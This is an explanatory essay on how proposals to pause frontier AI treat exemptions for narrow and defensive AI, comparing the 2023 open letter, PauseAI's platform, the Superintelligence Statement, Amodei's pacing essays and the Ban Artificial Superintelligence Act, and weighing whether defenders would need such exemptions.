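# Exemptions for narrow and defensive AI in proposals to pause frontier AI

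## What an exemption from an AI pause is, and how it can fail

A pause on frontier AI, or moratorium, is a halt to training or deploying AI systems above some threshold, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Campaign groups, researchers and, since September 2026, members of the US Congress have proposed such pauses, chiefly because they fear that developers will lose control of a system more capable than people, or that somebody will use one to do harm on a huge scale. Almost none of these proposals would stop all AI. An exemption, or carve-out, lets a class of systems, uses or users continue when a pause would otherwise stop them.

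A drafter can exempt a system by defining the pause narrowly enough to leave it out, or by defining the pause broadly and making an exception for it. The two approaches may have the same result, but they place the burden of proof differently. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, takes the first approach. Its proposed training ban covers general systems, which leaves out image recognition for cancer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), takes the second. Developers need explicit permission to exceed the treaty's limits, and those who exceed them without it are presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

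### What a pause would stop

Developers first train a model on a large body of data (pre-training), then train it further for particular tasks or behaviour (post-training). After that they deploy it, and people run it (inference). Meanwhile, researchers look for ways to get more capability out of the same hardware. A pause can restrict any of these activities. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe separate capacities that governments would have to build to limit training, post-training and inference, and list controls on research as another kind of intervention.

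Proposals differ in which combination of activities they would restrict. The open letter of March 2023 asked only for a six-month halt to training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and did not cover products already on the market, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained. The bill now before Congress goes further. During its pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs, cap the retraining of older models and restrict some research, but let people keep using existing models.

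Whether a tool needs an exemption depends on the stage at which the pause applies. A hospital that only runs a finished model needs no exemption from a halt on training, but a security company that wants to retrain the same model on last month's attacks may well need one. The demand for exemptions would also grow if a pause came late. Barnett and colleagues point out that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments have to regulate inference, which brings ordinary daily use under the rules.

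### Why proposals leave some AI alone

Medicine is usually the first reason given for an exemption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that employs Scher and Barnett, argues for a long global halt. In the *Summary* of its governance research, MIRI expects narrow AI to keep helping with biological and medical problems throughout the halt. Industry is the next reason, and self-driving cars are the usual example. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that broad restrictions forgo potential benefits and that most proposals therefore plan for the agreement to end. An exemption keeps some of those benefits while the restrictions last.

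Exemptions also have a political motive. Barnett and colleagues say the design of a halt must consider political viability, along with preserving AI's benefits and being able to reverse the halt later. Supporters are already scarce. The congressional bill faced long odds when its sponsors unveiled it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants a slower pace but rejects a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI brings great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. A generous exemption for medical AI partly addresses the point about benefits, but not the other two.

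The remaining reason for an exemption is protection, which is the hardest to handle. A pause on new models leaves the old ones in circulation. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training exceeded the limit they propose. Many of these have published weights (the trained parameters), and the draft's commentary, they concede that nobody can feasibly prevent people from using them. They also foresee a period in which AI systems can attack critical infrastructure before defenders have hardened all of it. Anyone defending a hospital network in that period has some claim to good tools. Scher and colleagues treat the attacker's advantage as a reason for a halt because they think defence alone will not keep up, and they give biological weapons as a possible example. They may be right, but that does not settle which tools defenders should have during the halt.

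### Four properties a rule can refer to

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform 10²² FLOP in around a week. At that rate, the same chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

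A narrow AI system is built and trained for a fixed, limited set of tasks, such as reading number plates from camera images. A general-purpose AI system can perform many kinds of task, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a lease, correct a computer program and explain a laboratory procedure.

Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks and act on the world without close human direction. A program that suggests a reply to an email has very little autonomy. One that takes the instruction "book my trip" and then searches, compares and pays has much more. Autonomy and generality don't always go together. A self-driving car, for example, is highly autonomous but narrow.

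A capability is dual-use when it serves both protection and attack. Software that finds a security flaw in a web server helps a thief as much as it helps the owner who wants to fix the flaw.

### Narrow AI and defensive AI

People who argue for exemptions often conflate an exemption for narrow AI with one for defensive AI. Defensive AI is AI used to prevent, detect, withstand or repair harm, for example by fixing software flaws or designing vaccines. Its opposite is offensive capability, the ability to help cause such harm, whatever the developer intended.

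The exemptions for narrow and defensive AI rest on different grounds. The case for exempting narrow AI is that a system with one job is far from superintelligence, so it adds little to the risk of losing control. The case for exempting defensive AI is that somebody needs the protection, but an inspector can't infer from that need how the system works or what else it can do. When Scher and colleagues mention carve-outs for self-driving cars and medical technology, they are mostly arguing from narrowness.

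A narrow system can still be dangerous. In defending its letter, the Future of Life Institute noted that researchers showed in 2022 that a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs could instead generate novel biochemical weapons. An exemption for narrow AI or for medical AI would have covered that model, because it did one kind of task and was built for medicine.

A system can also be both defensive and general. Finding a subtle flaw in an unfamiliar program takes skill in reading code, reading documentation, and guessing what the programmer meant, and general models have all of these skills. If the best available tool is a general model, an exemption for narrow AI does not cover it.

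The word "defence" causes further confusion because governments also use it to mean the military. The EU AI Act excludes systems that companies place on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that comparable exclusions recur across the countries it covers. These exclusions depend on the customer's line of work. They cover both software that picks bombing targets and software that guards a power grid, but they do not help a civilian hospital that wants to repair its own network.

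### Six test systems

Rules for what to exempt look better in the abstract than they are, so it helps to test each one on particular systems. The six below range from an easy case to some very awkward ones.

1. An image classifier for cancer takes a scan or a photograph of tissue and returns the probability that it shows a tumour. It has no other function, and a doctor decides what to do with the number.
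2. A protein-structure predictor, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. Biologists use the shape to work out what the protein does and where a drug might attach to it.
3. A large protein or genome language model learns the patterns of biological sequences much as a chatbot's model learns those of text, and can then write new sequences. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins, while Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, works on DNA and also estimates the effect of mutations.
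4. An automated system that finds and patches software flaws searches a program for errors that an attacker could exploit and confirms each one by triggering it. It then writes a repair and checks that the program still works.
5. A general frontier model open only to vetted defenders has the full range of abilities of the best current models, but its developer gives access only to approved users, such as the security teams of hospitals or software makers. The restriction lies in the access rules, and the model itself could do other work.
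6. A mid-sized general open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, can write, program and answer questions, though less well than the frontier models. Its developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

Any sensible rule should exempt the cancer classifier. AlphaFold is also narrow, though a protein's shape can interest someone studying a toxin as well as a cure. ESM3 and Evo 2 are harder to call narrow. They handle only biological sequences, but they are flexible within biology and can propose molecules that do not exist in nature.

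The patching system has a defensive purpose, but an input that triggers a flaw is the beginning of an attack. The system may also be a narrow product built on a general language model. The frontier model for vetted defenders depends entirely on controlled access for a limited set of users, which Barnett and colleagues call structured access. Structured access is no longer possible for the open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. A treaty can still limit large-scale retraining of the model, as Scher and colleagues propose.

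### How an exemption fails

An exemption can fail by leaving a useful defensive tool banned. According to The Standard's account of the congressional bill, a security company that was fine-tuning a covered model to write patches would have to stop when the pause began, while criminals who had downloaded model weights could carry on as before. An exemption can also fail by allowing offensive capability, as a blanket exemption for medical AI would have done with the drug-design model.

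An exemption can fail by allowing AI useful for attack or by excluding AI useful for defense, and moving its limits to reduce one error increases the other. When the same capability serves both purposes, as with software that finds security flaws, no limit based on capability alone avoids both errors. The drafter then has to consider something else, perhaps who holds the tool and what happens to its output.

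The harm from each of the two errors also varies by field. Scher and colleagues fear that in biology, attacks take few resources and defence is infeasible. In that case, a single leak could do more harm than many useful tools do good. They allow that defenders may eventually harden all critical software. If so, a pause that bars a good patching tool prolongs the period in which attackers have the advantage. A drafter could therefore reasonably accept more risk of leakage in cybersecurity than in biology.

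Developers will also try to stretch any exemption to cover their own systems. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing a treaty, regardless of the intent behind those conditions. He is writing about how a pause ends, but companies have the same incentive to qualify for an exemption during one. A company with a large general model and one hospital among its customers has a strong incentive to describe the model as medical.

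An inspector must therefore also be able to apply the line in practice. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must first hand over the training code, give supervised access to the training data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China check at the data centre that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Both must agree in writing before the run starts, and either can refuse or demand changes.

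An inspector in that position can read code, sample data and count chips, but can't check what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. PauseAI's definition of "more powerful than GPT-4" combines criteria that can be checked with one that must be predicted. It covers a model if it has more than 10¹² parameters, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. An inspector can check the parameters and the FLOP, but expected capabilities require a forecast, and two honest inspectors could disagree about it. Finke finds a similar problem in conditions for relaxing a treaty, where the ones that best capture the real risk tend to be hard to verify.

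Instead of defining exemptions precisely, drafters can let an official decide what is exempt. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body may authorise carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else its Director-General deems safe. These may include training runs larger than the general ban allows, if the body oversees them. This allows for defensive tools that the drafters did not foresee, and inspectors only have to check that permission was given. But the United States and China could each veto a carve-out, and the draft does not require either to show that its objection is about safety.

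## What the public calls for a pause leave alone

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists its exemptions, which few other proposals do. Most public calls for a pause are short, so readers have to infer what they would still allow from their description of the halt. They mention medicine fairly often but rarely mention defence against cyberattack or disease, even though the halts in the later calls could last for years, which would give defenders more reason to want new tools.

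### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known call is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which has almost 32,000 signatories. It proposed a six-month pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It asked for the pause to be public and open to outside checks, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

The exemption is a single sentence, in which the signatories wrote that their call "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Emergent capabilities appear as a model grows, without anyone intending to train them. That description fits a chatbot's model much better than a cancer classifier, so nobody could reasonably read the letter as a call to stop work on tumour detection. But the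 signatories did not expressly limit the halt on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" to general systems. AlphaFold is far more powerful than GPT-4 at predicting the shape of a protein, so readers have to rely on common sense to exclude it.

Nine days later the Future of Life Institute published an FAQ that responded to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no number. The FAQ also referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test. Training a smaller model that outperformed GPT-4 would violate the pause under the letter's wording but not under the FAQ's.

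The institute also said that the call addressed "a very small pool of actors", the few developers capable of the largest training runs. Everyone else could continue, whatever they were building. This would probably have spared nearly all defensive work in 2023, since few security companies or vaccine laboratories were training at that scale. The signatories even encouraged developers to make existing systems more accurate, robust and trustworthy.

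Neither the letter nor the FAQ mentions defence, and the signatories had little reason to think about it. The letter lists propaganda, lost jobs and a loss of control to "nonhuman minds" as dangers, but not cyberattacks or engineered pathogens. Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of the time were not capable of significant cyberattacks. Six months without a new frontier model would also have set defenders back little, though a halt with no end date could set them back further.

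### Narrow AI in PauseAI's platform

PauseAI wants a halt with no end date. It proposes a treaty, signed by all UN member states, that would let developers train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee the systems' safety. PauseAI accepts that this may never be possible, in which case it would never allow the training. The platform dates from 9 October 2024 and was still the version on PauseAI's website in May 2026.

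PauseAI's three conditions for "more powerful than GPT-4" concern size, training compute and expected capabilities, not generality. A protein model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the limit, would meet the compute condition, and only the word "general" in the ban would keep it legal. The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on what "general" and "narrow" mean, but PauseAI defines neither. It says the ban does not target "narrow AI systems, like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer", and does not explain why it goes no further.

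PauseAI may well have a sensible reason for not giving a precise definition. A campaign platform doesn't need the precision of a statute, and companies could start picking a definition apart before any negotiation began. But its example, a cancer classifier, is the easiest of the six test systems and is little help in judging the others. AlphaFold is probably similar enough to be exempt, but ESM3 and Evo 2 might or might not be. The same is true of a patching system that does a narrow job but is built around a general language model.

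PauseAI's platform also calls for an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to approve new training runs above a certain size. Its example is 1 billion parameters, a thousandth of the parameter limit in the ban. PauseAI's remark about narrow AI applies only to the ban and is not repeated for approvals. A group of hospitals that wanted to train a cancer classifier with 1.5 billion parameters would therefore fall outside the ban but still need the agency's permission.

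The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, because the agency may approve a run that needs approval. Still, a hospital that has read that the ban does not target its work might be surprised to need approval. How much this matters depends on how quickly the agency answers and on what grounds it can refuse, and PauseAI specifies neither. The number is also only an example, and a higher one would remove much of the tension.

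PauseAI's rule on deployment could cause defenders more trouble than its rule on training. It would allow only models with no dangerous capabilities to be deployed, and again it makes no exception for narrow systems. Later standards would define which capabilities count as dangerous. If they include finding exploitable flaws in software, as they very likely would, the rule would block the automated patching system, which has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The rule might block a model that designs vaccines for a similar reason. PauseAI mentions neither cyber defence nor biodefence, so it offers no way of weighing the protection these tools offer against the harm they could do.

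Some of PauseAI's longer-term measures would also affect narrow AI indirectly. PauseAI expects hardware and training methods to improve until people can train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less. It therefore suggests that governments consider limiting chip improvements and the publication of more efficient training algorithms. The makers of medical AI use the same chips and many of the same algorithms. PauseAI's example of an algorithm that made training much more efficient is the Transformer, which today's chatbots and the protein model ESM3 both use.

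As training methods improve, the ban also covers a growing number of general models, because PauseAI still uses GPT-4 as its yardstick. The open-weight gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of PauseAI's limit. A developer planning a model of that size today could easily expect it to outperform GPT-4, which dates from early 2023, and the condition on expected capabilities would then forbid the training run.

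### Prohibiting only superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, made a much narrower demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence with a short preamble. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. The preamble defines superintelligence much as Scher and colleagues' treaty does.

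By that standard, all six test systems stay legal, including the frontier model for vetted defenders. The Statement has no clause on defence and, read literally, hardly needs one. Its preamble begins with the possibility that "innovative AI tools" will bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, contrasts such tools with the potentially dangerous technology that companies are pursuing instead. The Statement does not define a tool, though Anthony Aguirre of the same institute has proposed a definition elsewhere.

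The Statement avoids the question of exemptions only because it leaves out enforcement. According to its preamble, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade, so whoever enforces the prohibition would have to decide whether the next frontier model is a step in that development. If it is, the prohibition stops that model for everyone, including defenders. Otherwise, the prohibition applies only to the last step, which inspectors may not recognise in time. Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice, and it includes compute limits on systems far short of superintelligence and a list of exemptions.

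### Slowing down without a halt

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the next large public call, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They wanted Washington to back an international initiative because they think no single company or country can slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to a newsletter post welcoming it, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

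The employees' request would not halt anything, so it needs no exemptions. But it singles out one activity, automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If governments ever restricted that activity, they could leave cancer classifiers, protein models and most everyday use of chatbots alone. The patching system would be harder to exempt, because a program that can read, alter and test unfamiliar software has many of the abilities needed for AI engineering.

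Amodei borrowed the employees' phrase for his September essay, where he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in a team of outside evaluators, with access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
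2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he also briefly raised the idea of a global pause but thought an agreement on it unlikely.

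Amodei writes in the essay that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he describes his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. He treats disease as a reason to keep improving frontier AI, whereas PauseAI mentions cancer diagnosis to show that a halt on general systems would leave useful medical AI intact.

The dispute depends on how much of the medical benefit narrow systems can deliver without new general models, which is an empirical question. If they can deliver most of it, an exemption for narrow AI saves many lives at little risk. If the big advances need frontier models, a pause would block those advances even with the exemption, and its supporters should admit that loss. PauseAI offers one example and Amodei relies on a forecast, so neither has settled the question.

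The same disagreement extends to defence. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI systems, "pointed in the right direction", are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. He makes the defensive argument but opposes a halt, so he has no need to exempt defenders from one. A supporter of a pause could accept his premise but conclude that, if defenders need frontier models, a pause should let them have those models and stop everyone else.

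Amodei's second essay also outlines legislation with five principles. Three cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow development, by setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors unaided) and by pacing the frontier generally. A speed limit would delay a better defensive model but not block it. Whether that delay does harm depends on who else has to wait, since a rival laboratory would but a criminal with a downloaded model would not.

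thezvi, whose newsletter welcomed the employees' letter, wants Amodei to go further. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Under that condition, the only one of Amodei's objections to a pause that would largely survive is his belief that developers can build AI safely, and thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes this. If Amodei is wrong, the developer of a frontier model for defenders may not be able to control it.

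### Bills in Congress and votes on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. Whether the ban covers narrow AI in biology could depend on its exact wording, which news reports give differently. According to The Standard, the ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A narrow system that designed an exceptionally lethal virus might meet the second criterion, which does not require general intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times, the AI must be able "to plan and execute" the destruction, which a system that only designs viruses could not do.

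The temporary pause applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. This matches PauseAI's FLOP condition, but The Standard reports no requirement that the system be general. Under those terms, the pause would cover driving systems and protein models trained with that much compute, as well as chatbots. Work on systems below the threshold could continue.

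The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. An administration that disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving it understaffed, which would also delay new defensive models. After the pause, developers would still need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

Released systems would stay available. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. But the halt on modifying covered systems would affect their developers as well as the security company that wants to fine-tune one. If somebody discovered that a released model will help users break into a hospital's network, then on a literal reading its developer could not retrain it to refuse until the pause ended, because retraining is a modification. The developer might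 still be able to put filters around the model, but that is a weaker fix.

Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it would ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, Scripps News reports. If that ban applies to models of every size, it would cover a drug-design model that can generate biochemical weapons, which a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would almost certainly miss. Because "can help" is broad, the ban might also cover ESM3 or Evo 2, and with them some vaccine research. If the ban applies only above the threshold, it would not cover the small models.

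The wording on cyberattacks leaves more room for defenders. The new department would direct the elimination of "unauthorized cyberattacks" and other risky capabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A tester who breaks into a hospital's network at the hospital's request is not making an unauthorised attack. But a model needs the same skill for authorised and unauthorised attacks, so to eliminate only the unauthorised ones, the department would have to control who uses the model and for what. Neither ExecutiveGov nor The Standard mentions an exemption for defenders, although short news reports could easily have omitted one.

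The bill's chances have changed somewhat since its sponsors unveiled it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda. But The Standard reports that the Trump administration has ruled out requiring licenses for new models before release.

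Scripps News also describes two bipartisan bills in Congress that offer ways to stop individual models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses catastrophic risk. Neither bill depends on classifying AI as permitted or forbidden in advance. But an order to shut down a widely used model could suddenly deprive defenders of a tool they rely on, so the question of what they may keep using would still arise, with less time to answer it.

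Local voters have meanwhile restricted data centres. Landes reports that roughly 45 data-centre measures were on ballots across the United States in the November 2026 midterms, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Limiting construction can slow AI development, but it is a poor way to spare particular kinds of AI, because the same data centre can train both chatbots and protein models.

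### The calls compared

| Text | Date | Line drawn | What it leaves alone | Mention of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter and FAQ | March 2023 | No training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months | AI development in general; products already on the market | None |
| PauseAI platform | October 2024 | No training of general systems that meet any of three conditions, unless developers can guarantee safety | Narrow AI, with cancer diagnosis as the example, though large training runs need approval | None |
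| Future of Life Institute Statement | October 2025 | No development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | Everything less capable, including "innovative AI tools" | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", as The Decoder describes it | July 2026 | No halt; a request for the means to slow automated AI research | Everything, for now | Not applicable, as it halts nothing |
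| Amodei's two essays | September and November 2026 | No halt; limits on the pace of frontier development | Training and technical progress, at a slower rate | Yes, in November, as a benefit of AI and not as an exemption |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as The Standard and ExecutiveGov describe it | September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause at or above 10²⁵ operations until new rules are in place | Smaller systems; unmodified use of released ones | Cyberattack capabilities appear as a risk to eliminate; no reported exemption for defenders |

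## Whether defence needs an exemption during a pause

Of the recent public calls, only Amodei's second essay discusses AI as a means of defence, and Amodei opposes a halt. Anyone who wants both a pause and an exemption for defenders needs a further argument, with three premises:

1. Threats that AI could help people meet continue during a pause.
2. Meeting those threats takes AI above the pause's threshold.
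3. An exemption can admit that AI without also admitting offensive capability.

If all three are true, a pause should include a defensive exemption, because without one it leaves people more exposed to attack than they need to be. A pause without an exemption could still lower risk overall, even if hospitals suffered more attacks, if it greatly reduced the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system.

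Whether an exemption can exclude offensive uses depends on whether the drafter defines it by compute, generality, autonomy, purpose or user. The claims that threats continue during a pause and that defenders need AI above the threshold depend mostly on how many countries pause and whether people may keep using existing models.

### If one country pauses

In her September 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argued that any real pause would leave out important countries. She expected it to cover one or more Western countries at most, because each government stands to gain so much by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. The researchers least worried about safety would then work for laboratories in countries outside the pause, perhaps remotely. Other governments would invest heavily to get ahead, and their progress would limit how long the pause could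 last.

Belrose was writing about losing control of AI and said little about defence. But if she is right about who would pause, threats would continue, because new models would keep appearing abroad while defenders at home couldn't train better ones. David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the same debate, agreed that a halt by a single country "differentially advantages the least responsible actors" and wanted a multilateral agreement instead. A commenter on Belrose's essay called her picture a straw man, because advocates saw a pause as a stop-gap on the way to stronger international regulation. That is a fair description of Manheim's position, but a stop-gap could last a while, and defenders would have to deal with new threats until it ended.

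How long defenders would keep their lead depends mostly on open-weight models, because any criminal can download them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Suppose the United States stops training frontier models and everyone else carries on at the same speed. Within four to seven months, anyone can download a model as good as the best one American defenders have. If the defenders have only models from before the pause, each further month of the pause puts attackers another month ahead.

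| Length of pause | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Attackers 2 months ahead | Defenders 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | Attackers 8 months ahead | Attackers 5 months ahead |
| 24 months | Attackers 20 months ahead | Attackers 17 months ahead |

These figures may be too pessimistic. Developers abroad probably learn something from the leading American models, and would learn less if those models stopped improving. Belrose herself assumed that progress elsewhere would continue "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace". If developers abroad progressed at half speed, they would close a four-month gap in eight months and a seven-month gap in fourteen. After a year, attackers would be two months ahead in the first case and a month behind in the second.

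Defenders can download foreign models too. If the pause restricts only training, a hospital's security team can run any open-weight model that attackers run, so it loses its lead but doesn't fall behind. The congressional bill would make this harder for defenders because it bans fine-tuning and might not count a model first published abroad during the pause as released, while criminals would ignore both restrictions.

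A lead is useful because it lets defenders search for flaws with a tool that attackers don't have yet. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that access to powerful AI often favours defenders because they can probe their own systems and repair them first. But the repair has to reach users before the lead runs out. A four-month lead does little for a hospital that takes a year to install a patch, even if the software company ships it in a week.

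Keeping the defenders' lead also takes a much bigger exemption than it might seem, because somebody in the paused country has to go on training frontier models, even if only approved defenders may use them. A pause is meant to stop that training, and a developer can lose control of a model even if it is never released to the public. A smaller exemption that let defenders fine-tune and run existing or foreign models would only keep them level with attackers. The threats during a national pause are therefore real, but an exemption large enough to preserve the defenders' lead would come close to cancelling the pause.

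### If everyone pauses

If every country paused and the rules held, attackers would stop getting better models too. The best closed models would stay four to seven months ahead of the best open-weight ones for as long as the pause lasted, so defenders with access to the closed models would keep their lead without an exemption.

Cyber defenders could use that lead to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, since a fixed set of models can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program. New software would bring new flaws, but attackers would no longer get a better tool every few months. A global halt that worked might well leave cyber defenders better off, even though their own tools would stop improving too.

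No real halt would work that well. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks the world should have the option of restraining AI, and he examines how restraint would weaken over time. One cause is better algorithms, and he cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, because a tenfold saving takes just over three halvings. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years.

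The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the project with a tenth of the compute might need anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but he notes that automated research could speed up this progress. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. But a secret project could give an attacker useful help long before it reached that level.

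Better chips also weaken a pause over time. Belrose points out that most pause proposals don't restrict chip research, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Ten more years at that rate would make it sixteen times greater. An existing model could then, without retraining, try many more ideas and check its work more often for the same money. But defenders' models would gain as much as attackers', so cheaper chips raise the threat without clearly favouring either side.

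Biology is more worrying. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the risk of a biological catastrophe rises significantly as AI spreads the relevant skills, and that defences may not improve fast enough to compensate. A pause wouldn't remove those skills from models that people have already downloaded, which he counts as an argument for pausing earlier, if the world pauses at all. A lead also helps less than it does with software, because immunising a population takes much longer than updating software.

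Threats therefore still grow under a global pause, but more slowly. For the first year or two, most of the danger would come from existing AI, and defenders may be able to use existing AI to counter it.

### Whether existing models are enough

Most pause proposals would leave existing models in use. Manheim says a ban would apply to systems more dangerous than today's, and would allow new systems if developers could reasonably show that the risk was low. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's newsletter account of the 2023 debate, reports that participants agreed on little, though there was some agreement that a successful pause would ban frontier models and leave smaller ones legal, perhaps under a regulator. Advocates of a pause can therefore answer that defenders would keep their present tools, and that they have hardly begun to use them.

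The best evidence for that answer comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restriction. They think AI changes society over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly however fast the methods improve. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People surely use it more now, but a hospital that takes three years to adopt a new security tool would lose very little protection during a two-year halt at the frontier.

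Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless conclude the opposite, that "we need powerful AI systems on the defensive side to counter AI-enabled threats". If developers make models useless for finding bugs, defenders lose them while determined adversaries train their own. Google, for instance, has built language models into its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to see what breaks, and now finds potential security flaws more effectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk should be measured by the balance between offence and defence in each field, which investment in defence can shift.

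Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that controls on a model can stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. Protection therefore has to come later, from email filters, safer browsers and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials. They want governments to pursue resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong, instead of nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

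Their argument works well against a pause that takes tools away from defenders, but less well against one that only halts new frontier models, because most of what they recommend can be done without them. A better email filter can use an existing model, and a rule that laboratories must check their customers doesn't need AI.

One objection is that attackers can also get more out of existing models, and probably faster than defenders, because they don't need a procurement committee's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A hospital that has been through this has good reason to test the next tool slowly. A criminal has less reason to wait, because a program that fails against most of its targets can still make money from the rest.

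This is a good objection to complacency, but it doesn't show that defenders need AI above the threshold. If attackers are ahead because they adopt tools faster, hospitals would be slow to adopt a better model too. They would benefit more from staff, money and quicker patching, all of which a pause would allow.

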